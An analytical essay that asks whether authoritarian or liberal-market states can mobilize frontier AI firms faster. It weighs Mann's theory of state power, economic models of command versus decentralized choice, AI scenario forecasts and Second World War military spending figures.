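# Whether authoritarian or liberal-market states can mobilize AI firms faster in a crisis or race

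## What it means for a state to mobilize AI firms

A state mobilizes a firm when it directs the firm's people, equipment and output to a purpose the state has set, by order, payment, pressure or consent. Governments have done this with shipyards, car plants and drug makers, mostly in wars and emergencies. Analysts now consider how states might mobilize frontier AI firms, which train models at or near the best level of capability, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. They usually compare political systems. In a party-state such as China, one ruling party controls government, courts and appointments, and has influence inside private firms. A liberal-market state such as the United States has competitive elections, independent courts and mainly private ownership. Some analysts expect the party-state to be quicker because firms there can hardly refuse,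 while others doubt that giving orders quickly would produce results sooner.

The dispute has no single answer, partly because "faster" can refer to four different things.

### Four stages

Suppose intruders are breaking into the control systems of water utilities, and a government wants a frontier model adapted to find and repair the flaws within 60 days. Officials first have to decide what they need, which means accepting the reports as true, settling on a model as the remedy and picking a firm. They then have to secure the firm's compliance, which may take one phone call or three weeks of argument over price, liability and permitted uses. Next, the firm converts its operations by taking chips away from paying customers and engineers away from products, and by training the model on utility software. The last step is delivery, when the model runs on the utilities' own networks and repairs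 the flaws.

Suppose the stages take 10, 15, 25 and 10 days. A government that could skip the bargaining would save 15 of the 60 days, but it could lose them through one bad report. If utility managers hid the worst break-ins from their superiors, for example, the firm would adapt the model to the wrong software and everyone would have to start over. This is information distortion, in which subordinates who fear punishment or seek reward falsify or withhold reports. If a 45-day cycle fails half the time, the expected wait is 90 days (45 divided by the one-half chance of success). If a 60-day cycle fails one time in ten, the expected wait is about 67 days. The 45-day cycle would be faster if the failure rates were swapped, so quick compliance alone is not enough to show which government would mobilize firms faster.

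Government deadlines for mobilizing AI firms may cover only part of the process. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told its buyers to get the latest models deployed within 30 days of public release. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes this as a primary criterion for future purchases. The 30 days begin after a company has built a model for its own reasons, so the rule covers little besides delivery. Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, expected the department itself to hold up even that step. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he names data sharing, testing, contracting and the formal permission to run software on military networks as barriers. The Department of War's strategy memo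 (2026) also gives the military departments 30 days to hand over catalogs of their data, and cites a May 2021 memorandum that had already told them to keep such catalogs. The repeated instruction suggests that a state can have trouble getting its own offices to comply before it approaches any firm.

### What there is to redirect

Compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI models, can be redirected to military work with far less retooling than a car factory needed to make tanks in wartime. The same chips can serve a bank in the morning and a military project in the afternoon. But chips are scarce, and AI firms often rent them, so a government order that binds only the lab may not cover the chips the lab uses. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes control over a model's release as a triangle of labs, cloud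 providers and governments.

Access to a finished model is easier to get, because a trained model is a file and a state can sign a contract for what a company already sells. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026 to deploy their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. This is mobilization in a limited sense, since the government gets the product but does not change the company's research agenda.

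Researchers are harder for a state to mobilize than a firm's other assets, because they can resign, emigrate or quietly stop trying, and they can't be ordered to have ideas. The Cairo Review essay warns that a nationalized lab could fall behind, even with privileged access to state compute, if it lost its best people or answered mainly to bureaucratic reporting lines. This remains a prediction, since neither Washington nor Beijing had nationalized a frontier lab when the essay appeared in mid-2026. Progress is also harder to check than in a tank factory, where an inspector can count the output. A model's ability to find undiscovered flaws becomes clear only in use, which gives firms and officials more room to overstate it.

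Mobilization also involves deployment, meaning who may use a model, when and for what. Car makers had no say in where the tanks they built were used, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests or write limits into the contract. The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over such limits in early 2026.

### Crisis and race

The water-utility case is a crisis, a sudden emergency in which weeks or months matter and the need is fairly clear. A race, such as the contest to build AI that can take over AI research, lasts years, and nobody knows in advance which method will win. In a crisis, the state mostly wants to move existing resources to where they are needed, so putting them all under one command has an obvious appeal. Single command is riskier in a race because it can commit the state to one technical approach, and it may lose years if that approach is wrong.

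*Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner self-published in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025), discusses two precedents for state mobilization in its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*. In early 2020, the United States went from denying the threat of COVID-19 to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb, the standard example of rapid state technology development, took longer to get started. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got $6,000 for research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941, about two years later.

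### Despotic and infrastructural power

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power, which helps explain why a state might be quick at one stage of mobilization and slow at another. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state elite can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Mann's example is the Red Queen, who shouts "off with his head" and is obeyed, provided the person is at hand. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory, for instance by taxing wages at source.

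A state can have despotic power without infrastructural power, or the reverse. Despotic power depends on nobody having a right to be consulted, while infrastructural power depends on literacy, records, money and fast communication, which belong to society at large and which no ruler can simply decree. An emperor could own all of China in principle and still struggle to control anyone out of his sight. Mann derives four ideal types: feudal states are low on both kinds of power, imperial states are high only on despotic power, "bureaucratic" states are high only on infrastructural power, and authoritarian states are high on both. Modern capitalist democracies come close to the bureaucratic type. Their states do not set their own goals, but they can enforce a decision once groups in society have settled on it.

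When a state mobilizes AI firms, despotic power should shorten the deciding and compliance stages, while infrastructural power should matter more for conversion and delivery. Mann suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, and that neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as "despotically weak" Britain did. Mann makes both claims in a parenthesis and gives no figures, so they are hypotheses to test against production records. If they hold, present-day China may not win at every stage, even though it seems to have plenty of both kinds of power.

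Mann's other remark suggests that the United States may have trouble mobilizing AI firms. Capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weak groups, he writes, but "feeble in relation to dominant groups". The big AI and cloud companies are surely a dominant group. A government that can tax an engineer's salary at source may still be unable to take over her employer's data center.

### Who holds which view

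In *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage* (The Strategist, 2024), Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that authoritarian states are steady customers for AI firms because they buy surveillance technology. Government contracts also give firms access to training data, and these states put national goals ahead of enforcing privacy and copyright law. Governments can also direct resources through state-owned enterprises and sovereign wealth funds. Only this power to direct resources bears directly on mobilization. The other factors explain why an AI industry might grow well under such a regime in ordinary times, but not whether the state could redirect it in an emergency.

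In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Zhang argues that China's hierarchy can align legislation, administrative approval and local trials more quickly once the state decides that a sector is strategic. Zhang's example is driverless taxis, which had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States, although American companies such as Waymo began experimenting years earlier. This is decent evidence that China can clear the way faster for firms that already want to deploy. It doesn't test the harder case of a firm that would rather keep its chips for paying customers.

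Zhang also sees weaknesses in the Chinese system. In the same forum entry, Zhang warns that sharp regulatory swings scare investors. In an interview with The Strategist, *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang finds "few, if any, positive outcomes" in the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020. In *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, Zhang (2025) credits decentralized American regulation with more resilience and more room for local experiment. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that the new five-year plan promises leading firms "greater autonomy" in choosing technical routes on state-funded projects. Beijing, too, seems to doubt that command is a good way to direct firms in a race.

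*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents the centralization argument as a month-by-month scenario. In mid-2026, China's leader starts to nationalize AI research. Companies must share information immediately, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective around one firm, "DeepCent". The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80 percent of new chips go to a single guarded zone. In February 2027, advisers warn the American president that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the president only adds security terms to a contract. By August, the White House has a contingency plan under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize government orders and direct scarce supplies for national defense. The plan would take data centers from trailing companies and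 give them to the leading one, "OpenBrain", raising its share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent.

In the scenario, the party-state starts centralizing about a year earlier but does not take the lead. DeepCent still moves at half of OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, mainly because it is short of chips.

Aschenbrenner predicts that the liberal-market US will also centralize AI development, late and then all at once. In this forecast, by 2027 or 2028 the US government runs an AI project in some form, the labs merge "voluntarily" (Aschenbrenner's quotation marks), and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. This would not require formal nationalization, and the government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The prediction rests more on concerns about espionage, safety and the chain of command than on speed.

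Several writers reject the prediction that states will take control of AI, or the view that they should. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misleading AI policy. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a forum reply, notes that armies came to depend on electricity, steel and computing while the state remained a customer. Adam Thierer opposes central management of AI on principle in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

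*AI 2027* and "The Project" present arguments rather than observed mobilizations, so they are not evidence of how fast a state can move. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable AI progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) found no formal government project by June 2026, though the deadline had not yet passed. Neither assessment measures how long a president would need to move a data center from one company to another. The scenarios are useful because they spell out a chain of steps, and researchers could check each step against a real case.

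On the other side, David Lin, a former CIA analyst, argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) that market forces have driven China's AI progress as much as state direction has, amid price wars and provincial rivalry that Beijing struggles to govern. Lin accepts that Beijing has the legal means to compel its firms, but his account complicates both positions. If competition produced the models, a crisis order could draw on them quickly, but years of such orders might weaken that competition.

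Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, concedes more to the party-state. In *The 30-Day problem* (2026), Enow writes that China's government can decide on a Monday to put a new model into its surveillance apparatus and have it running nationwide by Friday. Enow cites no instance of this, and the claim fits all four stages into one working week. Enow responds to this speed advantage by arguing that unchecked speed compounds errors, and that the Pentagon's 30-day target depends on models that private capital has already paid for. Enow also claims that China increasingly struggles to match Western frontier models, but this looks weak because the two-year scorecard put leading Chinese models only three to six months behind.

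### Regime type and economic system

Much of this debate relies on comparing China with the United States, which cannot settle it because the two countries differ in several relevant ways. They differ in whether rulers face elections and independent courts, in whether the state or the market allocates capital, chips and staff, and in their access to advanced chips. If a Chinese project finished late, the cause might be frightened officials, state allocation or a lack of advanced chips, and comparing it with an American project would not show which.

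Other cases partly separate regime type from chip access, commercial competition and state direction of the economy. The United Arab Emirates is authoritarian, but when Zhang wrote in 2024 it could still buy the American chips that China could not, and a state-funded institute there had built Falcon, a language model that was competitive with Meta's and Alphabet's by several measures. China combines one-party rule with some of the fiercest commercial competition in the industry, if Lin is right. Wartime Britain kept its parliament and courts while the government directed labor and materials across the economy.

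## What economic models say about command and decentralized choice under time pressure

In *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design*, the economist Stiglitz (1989) observes that almost all countries abandon the market for direct controls in wartime, as Britain did when it directed labor and materials from the center. He finds this odd because economists praise prices for conveying information about what is scarce, and a war produces far more of that information than an ordinary year. He allows that countries may be making a mistake, because people feel safer when somebody seems to be in control, but he also suggests that command might be faster.

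He and other economists have tested this idea with small formal models. Most of these models leave out parties, courts and elections. They compare command, where one authority chooses, with decentralized choice, where several firms decide separately.

### A planner who cannot see costs

Suppose two AI labs could each adapt a model to protect the water utilities, but only one needs to do it. Each lab knows only its own costs in staff time and compute. *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay* (Bolton and Farrell, 1990) models this kind of situation. In every period, each firm chooses whether to enter or wait, and it cannot recover what it spends on entering. Alternatively, a planner can order one firm to start at once, but it must choose at random because it cannot see the firms' costs.

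Suppose the finished job is worth 1 to society, and each of two labs independently has a cost of 0.2 or 0.6 with equal odds. A lab receives 0.7 if it does the job alone and 0.2 if both labs do it. An ideal planner who knew the costs would be able to pick a lab with a cost of 0.2 three times in four, and society would gain 1 − (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.70 on average.

The blind planner pays 0.2 half the time and 0.6 half the time, so society gains 0.60 on average. The 0.10 loss comes entirely from the one time in four that the planner picks the expensive lab when the other one was cheap, which wastes 0.4.

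If the labs decide for themselves, a cheap lab enters immediately because it expects to earn 0.25 after costs, even though its rival may enter too. An expensive lab waits because it would expect to lose 0.15 by entering. So when the labs' costs differ, the cheaper one does the job at once, and nobody has to find out which one it is. Decentralized choice causes losses when the costs are the same. If both labs are cheap, both enter, and the duplicate entry wastes 0.2 one time in four, or 0.05 on average. If both are expensive, neither enters in the first period. In an extreme emergency, where a job not started in the first period is worthless, that delay forgoes a gain of 0.4 one time in four, or 0.10 on average. The total average loss in such an emergency is 0.15, compared with 0.10 under the planner.

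If delay destroys no value, the ranking reverses and decentralized choice does better than the planner. Two high-cost labs that have seen each other hold back will each enter with a 20 percent chance per period, the probability that makes entering and waiting equally profitable. The remaining waste in this case comes from both labs entering in the same period, which happens in one standoff in nine. The total loss from decentralized choice falls to about 0.07. With these numbers, the planner does better only if each period of delay destroys more than about 19 percent of the job's value.

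If the two possible costs are instead 0.1 and 0.9, picking the wrong lab is much more expensive, and the planner's average loss doubles to 0.20. Decentralized choice loses only 0.05 even in the extreme emergency, because duplicating a cheap job wastes little and failing to start an expensive one gives up little.

| Possible costs | Planner picks at random | Labs decide, only the first period counts | Labs decide, delay is free |
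|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | about 0.07 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.05 | about 0.03 |

*Average loss compared with the ideal. The last figure assumes that a lone lab receives 0.95 and that each lab receives 0.1 if both enter, since an expensive lab would otherwise never start.*

With equal odds and extreme urgency, random command is better only if the gap between the two costs is less than half the value of the job. Urgency alone is therefore not enough to justify command. Bolton and Farrell likewise call decentralization undesirable in urgent problems "when private information is less important".

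This fits the water-utility crisis fairly well if several frontier labs could do the work at similar cost. It fits a race badly because, when nobody knows which technical approach will work, the labs may differ enormously in how close they are to succeeding, and each knows more about its own progress than any ministry does.

A government can also shorten the standoff without giving orders, by paying more. If it raises the reward for a lab that enters alone from 0.7 to 0.9, each expensive lab enters with a 43 percent chance per period. The average further wait after the first period drops from 1.8 periods to 0.5, but the chance that both labs enter together rises from 11 to 27 percent. A state that can tolerate some duplicated work can speed up entry this way. The price wars that Lin describes in China suggest that duplication is the more likely problem in AI there, since firms have shown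 little reluctance to enter.

Stiglitz analyzes a similar contest and adds a reason why command might work well at first. A market economy drives out many bad firms before an emergency begins, so a planner who picks at random is choosing from a better-than-random sample. This screening loses its value as firms change and good people leave, and Stiglitz expects an economy to have more difficulty the longer it suspends the market. A government that picked a leading AI lab in 2026 would likewise benefit from years of earlier competition, but it would know much less three years into a state project about who else could have done the work.

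In another of Stiglitz's models, markets can also be slow because firms may take up an excellent project less readily than a mediocre one. Each firm expects rivals to spot the excellent project too and drive its profit to zero. If two firms notice a project that would pay a lone entrant twice its cost, the chance that at least one of them starts it is 75 percent. If ten firms notice a project that would pay a lone entrant 2.2 times its cost, the chance is only about 58 percent. The model assumes that competition wipes out all the profit, which seems too strong for AI, where several firms have sold similar models at once. Still, uncoordinated choice does have this weakness, and a government could remove it by promising the work to one firm.

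### One approval or two

Bolton and Farrell assume that firms know their own costs. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) instead assumes that everyone makes mistakes, so results depend on how an organization combines people's judgments. In the model, two reviewers judge a stream of good and bad projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs both approvals. In a polyarchy, the paper's term for a system with several independent decision makers, one approval is enough, and a project that the first reviewer rejects goes to the second. A market works roughly like this, since an inventor turned away by one firm can try another.

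Suppose two reviewers each independently pass a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. The hierarchy accepts a project only if both reviewers pass it, so it accepts 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of bad ones. The polyarchy rejects a project only if both reviewers reject it, so it accepts 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 percent of good projects and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 percent of bad ones. Of 100 projects, half of them good, the hierarchy launches 32 good and about 5 bad, and the polyarchy launches 48 good and about 26 bad.

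Whether the hierarchy or the polyarchy does better depends on what the projects are worth. If a good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 1, the hierarchy earns 0.275 per project considered and the polyarchy 0.225. If a good project earns 3 instead, the hierarchy earns 0.915 and the polyarchy 1.185. The two are equal when a good project earns about 1.31. Sah and Stiglitz explain that the systems differ only in that the polyarchy launches projects on which the two reviewers disagree, so it does better whenever those projects are worth launching on average.

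In a crisis with a known solution, requiring a second approval may well be worthwhile, because a faulty repair could shut off a city's water, while a repair that works brings a limited gain. In a race with an unknown solution, one successful method may outweigh several failures, which favors letting many firms try. This contradicts the common intuition that a race calls for a single national project.

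Most new ideas fail, which weakens the argument for polyarchy in a race. If only one project in ten is good, a good one has to earn almost 12 times what a bad one loses before the polyarchy does better. AI research might meet that condition, but it is a demanding one. The problem is smaller when reviewers can set their own standards, as Sah and Stiglitz (1984) allow in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. Each firm in a polyarchy then becomes stricter, because it knows the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it receives. In one version, with equal gains and losses and evenly distributed errors of judgment, the polyarchy earns more whenever fewer than half of the projects are good.

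These calculations leave out time, as Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge, and including it helps the polyarchy. Suppose each review takes a month. Under the original numbers, a good project in the polyarchy starts after one month with probability 0.8 and after two months with probability 0.16. In the hierarchy, it starts after two months with probability 0.64 and otherwise never starts. Extra layers of approval take time even if all the officials are competent and honest. A hierarchy is also more exposed to one slow official, because no project can start without that person's approval. A party-state that gives orders quickly may therefore still choose slowly if many offices have to agree first.

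### What the center can know

Bolton and Farrell's model assumes an uninformed planner. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that real planners might not be much better informed, because the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows local facts that matter mainly in one place and for a short time. Prices let people respond to one another's knowledge without collecting it. Oskar Lange had argued in 1936 that a planning board could get the same result by setting prices itself and adjusting them when shortages appeared. Hayek's side answered that a board could not gather the knowledge in time, or compute with it if it did. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness*, a short online note, also attributes to Hayek the separate point that some of this knowledge cannot be put into words.

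An AI lab has plenty of such knowledge. Its engineers may sense that a training run is going wrong before they can say why, and they know which colleague can fix it. A ministry could miss this knowledge even if it asked for weekly reports.

It is also hard to specify in an order exactly what is wanted. Stiglitz notes that when planners set a price for "nails", factories made short ones from any cheap material, and when planners fixed the length, the nails could still be brittle. Market states have the same problem when they buy things. The US Defense Department once needed 30 pages of small print to describe a plain white T-shirt. A frontier model is far harder to describe, so a firm under orders could meet a benchmark and still deliver something that doesn't help. In an ordinary market, the buyer would discover this and go elsewhere. An essay on the economics site Econlib argues that wartime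 planners performed worse than modern distributors mainly because they lacked this kind of feedback, not because they were corrupt or stupid.

Veetil (2017), in *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems*, uses a simulation to weigh the speed of central coordination against its sensitivity to bad information. Numbered agents stand on a line in random order and must sort themselves from lowest to highest. In the centralized version, everyone reports a number to a coordinator, who puts them all in place in a single step. In the decentralized version, which runs for 1,000 steps, neighbors compare numbers and swap places if they are in the wrong order. The centralized version was much faster, but it performed worse when agents sometimes reported a wrong number. An agent who misreports takes another agent's place, and the displaced agent then has to go somewhere else too. A mistake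 between neighbors does little damage, and later swaps can undo it.

Veetil explains the difference with an analogy from the mathematician John von Neumann. Binary code is compact, but a single error can ruin the message. In binary, 80 degrees is 1010000, and an error in the first digit turns it into 16. A nerve that sends one pulse per degree needs more signals, but if one pulse goes missing, the brain still receives 79.

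Veetil models a sorting task, which differs from mobilizing AI firms, and the model's agents make honest mistakes at random. Subordinates who fear punishment err in one direction, by reporting that things are going better than they are. Random errors may partly cancel out when a planner adds up many reports, but errors in the same direction do not. Researchers have tried to measure how often officials falsify figures and how much this varies between countries.

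Stiglitz gives a more favorable account of central coordination. In the model, a decision needs information from two offices, and each takes one, two or three periods to collect its part. Because information goes stale and neither office knows when the other will finish, both aim for the third period. A coordinator who knew how long each part would take could often bring the decision forward, which is worth more when time is short. Stiglitz also concludes that the coordinator becomes more valuable as the time needed becomes less predictable, as it does in war. This conclusion looks doubtful, because the formula treats a decision as ready after two periods even when one part takes three. If all three durations are equally likely, the coordinator saves exactly one period in one-third of cases, but the formula gives seven-ninths. This error does not affect the argument that a coordinator is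 worth more when time is short.

### Loyal officials and projects that nobody stops

A ruler who fears being overthrown may not want the best available reviewers, although the discussion so far has assumed that the person at the top does. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study the trade-off between loyalty and competence in "Dictators and Their Viziers". One of them calls their work a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is not useful for precise forecasts.

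A weak ruler has reason to hire an adviser with poorer judgment, and to accept worse advice on everything else, because a competent adviser can tell when a plot would succeed. Suppose an enemy offers the adviser a bribe to join a plot. The adviser gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds and loses 20 by joining one that fails, and half of all plots would succeed. An adviser who cannot tell which ones would succeed expects to lose 5 by joining, and so stays loyal. A competent adviser joins the half that would succeed. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) finds a similar trade-off for a different reason. In its model, subordinates choose how loyal to be based on how well they could do without the dictator. An able official has better prospects under the next ruler and so has less reason to defend this one.

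Even a small loss of competence can erase the hierarchy's advantage. In the earlier example, where reviewers pass good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3, and a good project earns 1 while a bad one loses 1, the hierarchy earned 0.275 and the polyarchy 0.225. If loyalty appointments leave the hierarchy with reviewers who pass good projects with probability 0.75 and bad ones with probability 0.35, it earns only 0.22. This assumes that firms in the polyarchy keep hiring for competence and that the loyalty problem reaches the officials who judge AI projects. The second assumption is far from certain, because a secure ruler has less to fear from able subordinates and an official who evaluates chip designs is poorly placed to organize a coup.

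Sah and Stiglitz raise a related concern without assuming any plots. When the head of a hierarchy picks both a successor and a deputy, the two choices tend to be good or bad together. Hierarchies therefore end up more often with two competent or two incompetent people, while polyarchies more often have one of each. If this carries over to states, some authoritarian mobilizations should be excellent and others terrible, and a few famous successes would be weak evidence about the average.

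János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe socialist firms that kept running at a loss because they knew the state would cover it. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, show that this can happen even if the funder cares only about profit, although many people had blamed politics, such as the fear of unemployment.

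In one model, every project needs 1 unit of money per period. Good projects finish in one period, and poor ones take two. The project's manager knows which kind it is, but the funder cannot tell at the start. Suppose a poor project would eventually return 1.5. The funder would reject it if it knew the total cost was 2. After the first period, however, the first unit is already spent, so it makes sense to spend 1 more to get 1.5. Managers therefore won't believe a threat to cut off poor projects, and those with poor projects will apply if they gain from a completed project and would lose from an abandoned one.

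Dividing the money among several banks makes the threat to stop funding slow projects credible. The first bank has only 1 unit to lend, so a second bank would have to provide the rest and would want a share of the return. That gives the first bank less reason to supervise the project carefully, and the project might then return only 0.9. No second bank will lend 1 to get back 0.9, so the project stops, and managers who foresee this don't apply. Decentralized funding deters slow projects because banks supervise them less well.

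The same discipline also stops good projects that are slow. Dewatripont and Maskin add a very profitable two-period project to their model and find that small banks may push capable managers into quicker, less valuable work, while a central funder can wait. This supports the case for state funding in a race if the winning method takes many years and investors want results next quarter.

This model distinguishes between one large funder and many small ones, so it does not separate states from markets cleanly. A technology company that funds its own AI lab from huge cash reserves resembles the model's central bank more than its small banks, and could just as easily keep a failing approach alive. This problem also takes time to develop. A 60-day emergency hardly allows for a second round of funding, but in a race a doomed project can tie up scarce chips for years.

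### Whether a hierarchy can simply delegate

One objection is that a party-state could let several labs compete, stay out of their way, and step in only when an emergency required it. A market system lacks this option, so the hierarchy would seem to be at least as good in every situation.

The revelation principle seems to support this reply. It holds that a central decision maker can achieve whatever any other arrangement can by asking everyone to report what they know, under rules that give them reason to be honest. According to *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, by Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, delegation at best matches centralized decision making where the principle applies, and is frequently worse. In the case of the two labs, a planner who could run a well-designed auction would not need to pick at random and could avoid most or all of the 0.10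 loss. Even a rough idea of the costs would help. If the planner chose the right lab three times in four when the costs differed, the loss would fall to 0.05.

The result holds only if the rules cover every contingency and the center follows them. Melumad and colleagues also study contracts that can cover only a limited number of contingencies, where delegation may have some value. It is also hard to get honest reports from a firm that expects to lose by giving them. Suppose the low-cost labs exaggerate their costs to keep the state from taking over their chips, and the planner therefore picks the wrong lab three times in four. The loss rises to 0.15, which is more than if the planner had tossed a coin and the same as with decentralized choice in an extreme emergency.

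Sah and Stiglitz anticipate the delegation argument and call it misleading. A center with the right to intervene also has a duty to do so when something goes wrong, so it must keep collecting the information it would need. Subordinates know this and act accordingly. In their view, a hierarchy is equivalent to a polyarchy "only if there are hard and fast commitments not to intervene". They leave a full analysis for later and have not proved this formally.

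AI firms in a party-state have reason to doubt that any autonomy they are granted will last. China's new five-year plan promises leading firms more autonomy in choosing technical routes, but the same government began a crackdown on technology companies in 2020, and no independent court could hold it to the promise. A lab that expects officials to intervene again may avoid research directions they would find hard to accept. Researchers have looked for similar caution among Chinese officials, whose own superiors can take back the autonomy they grant.

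A liberal-market state can probably make a more credible promise to leave firms alone than an authoritarian state can, but the difference is one of degree. A state that gains from a reputation for keeping that promise may do so without a court to enforce it. American firms cannot be sure of being left alone either, since the Defense Production Act gives the president standing powers to intervene.

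### Command and competition in both kinds of state

These models compare ways of making decisions, so applying them to countries requires a further inference. Sah and Stiglitz say they did not examine the widespread belief that hierarchy and authoritarian government go together. Democracies use command in emergencies, as Stiglitz assumes in his puzzle about wartime, and party-states let firms compete, as China does in AI.

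Most real economies are also mixtures of hierarchy and polyarchy. If two competing firms each require two internal approvals, then with the original reviewers they together accept 87 percent of good projects and 17 percent of bad ones. They earn about 0.35 per project when a good one earns 1, and about 1.22 when a good one earns 3, beating both the pure hierarchy and the pure polyarchy in each case. However, this arrangement needs up to four reviewers instead of two. Either kind of state could adopt it by letting several well-run labs compete.

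The models also barely cover compliance, the stage where the two kinds of state probably differ most. In Bolton and Farrell's model, the planner names a firm and the firm starts work. Suppose each period of delay destroys 20 percent of the job's value. In the first example, with costs of 0.2 or 0.6, the planner and the labs acting alone do about equally well, each producing a gain of about 0.60. If the chosen lab spends one period arguing over price and liability, the planner's result drops to 0.48. A government that can command only after a long negotiation may therefore choose a firm at random, as the planner does, and still face the delay of a market. Avoiding that negotiation is a real advantage for a party-state, provided that its firms do the work rather than merely agree to it.

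The models don't establish how large these effects are in practice, and how well command has worked in democracies is disputed. The standard account of American production in the Second World War is that the Controlled Materials Plan, a central scheme for allocating metals, rescued a failing mobilization. *The Paradox of Planning*, a later reexamination, argues that the plan was too limited and came too late to explain the success, and that munitions may have arrived slowly at first simply because factories take time to build.

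## War production in the Second World War

The Second World War shows roughly how long factories take to build. It also allows a wider comparison than the models do, because six great powers with very different governments moved a large part of their economies to war within a few years of each other. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) calculates the share of national income that each spent on its military. The table gives the figures for four of the six.

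| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |

*Military spending as a percentage of national income. The Soviet figures use constant prewar prices and the others use current prices. The choice makes little difference for the United States and Germany. Soviet weapons became cheaper and food dearer during the war, so current prices would understate the Soviet burden.*

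### Starting early and climbing fast

Britain and the United States increased their war spending faster than Nazi Germany once they began to mobilize. In 1940, Germany spent 40 percent of its national income on war and the United States spent 2 percent, but much of that gap came from Germany's earlier start. Germany was already spending 23 percent in 1939, compared with 15 percent in Britain and 1 percent in the United States. Between 1939 and 1941, Germany's share rose by 29 percentage points and Britain's by 38. The American share rose by 31 points between 1941 and 1943. The comparison is a little unfair to Germany, because the table leaves out its increase before 1939, and a country that already spends a quarter of its income on arms has less other spending that it can easily cut.

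The other two Axis powers are stronger evidence against the idea that dictatorships mobilize quickly. Italy never spent more than 23 percent. Although Japan had been at war with China since 1937, it spent only 33 percent in 1942. Its share rose to 76 percent by 1944, and its economy collapsed soon afterwards.

A government that intends to attack can pick the date and arm for it, so part of Germany's lead reflects its plans for war rather than the speed of its ministries. The American delay partly reflects democratic politics. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, a study of industrial conversion for a Washington defense think tank, notes that US military spending never exceeded about 1.5 percent of GDP in any year from 1931 to 1938. Congress banned arms sales to countries at war. In 1939 Roosevelt turned down the army's plan for a single agency to run a war economy, partly to avoid political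 damage in peacetime. Two oceans made it easier to wait. Britain, a democracy much closer to Germany, began naval and air rearmament in 1931, though within strict financial limits, according to Harrison's lecture slides *World War II* (2019).

Percentages also don't show how much more military spending each point represents in a rich country. On a rough calculation from Harrison's figures, American military spending rose between 1941 and 1942 by about as much as the entire Soviet economy produced in 1942.

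### Why the Soviet Union stands out

Richer countries generally shifted more of their economies to war, and did it faster. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004) compares the rise in military spending during each power's first full year of war with its prewar income per head. Five of the six powers follow the pattern. The exception is the Soviet Union, which was the poorest of the six, with about 40 percent of German income per head, but moved resources several times faster than its income would predict and faster than any of the others.

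Harrison's explanation starts with the First World War, when poor countries ran short of food long before they ran out of shells. Armies took young men and horses from the farms, and the factories that had made cloth and tools for the countryside switched to supplying the army. Peasants then had little to buy, so they stopped selling grain and ate it themselves. Cities went hungry even where the country as a whole had enough food. Governments made matters worse by paying low fixed prices for grain. In Russia this helped bring down the regime. British and American farmers got higher prices and grew more.

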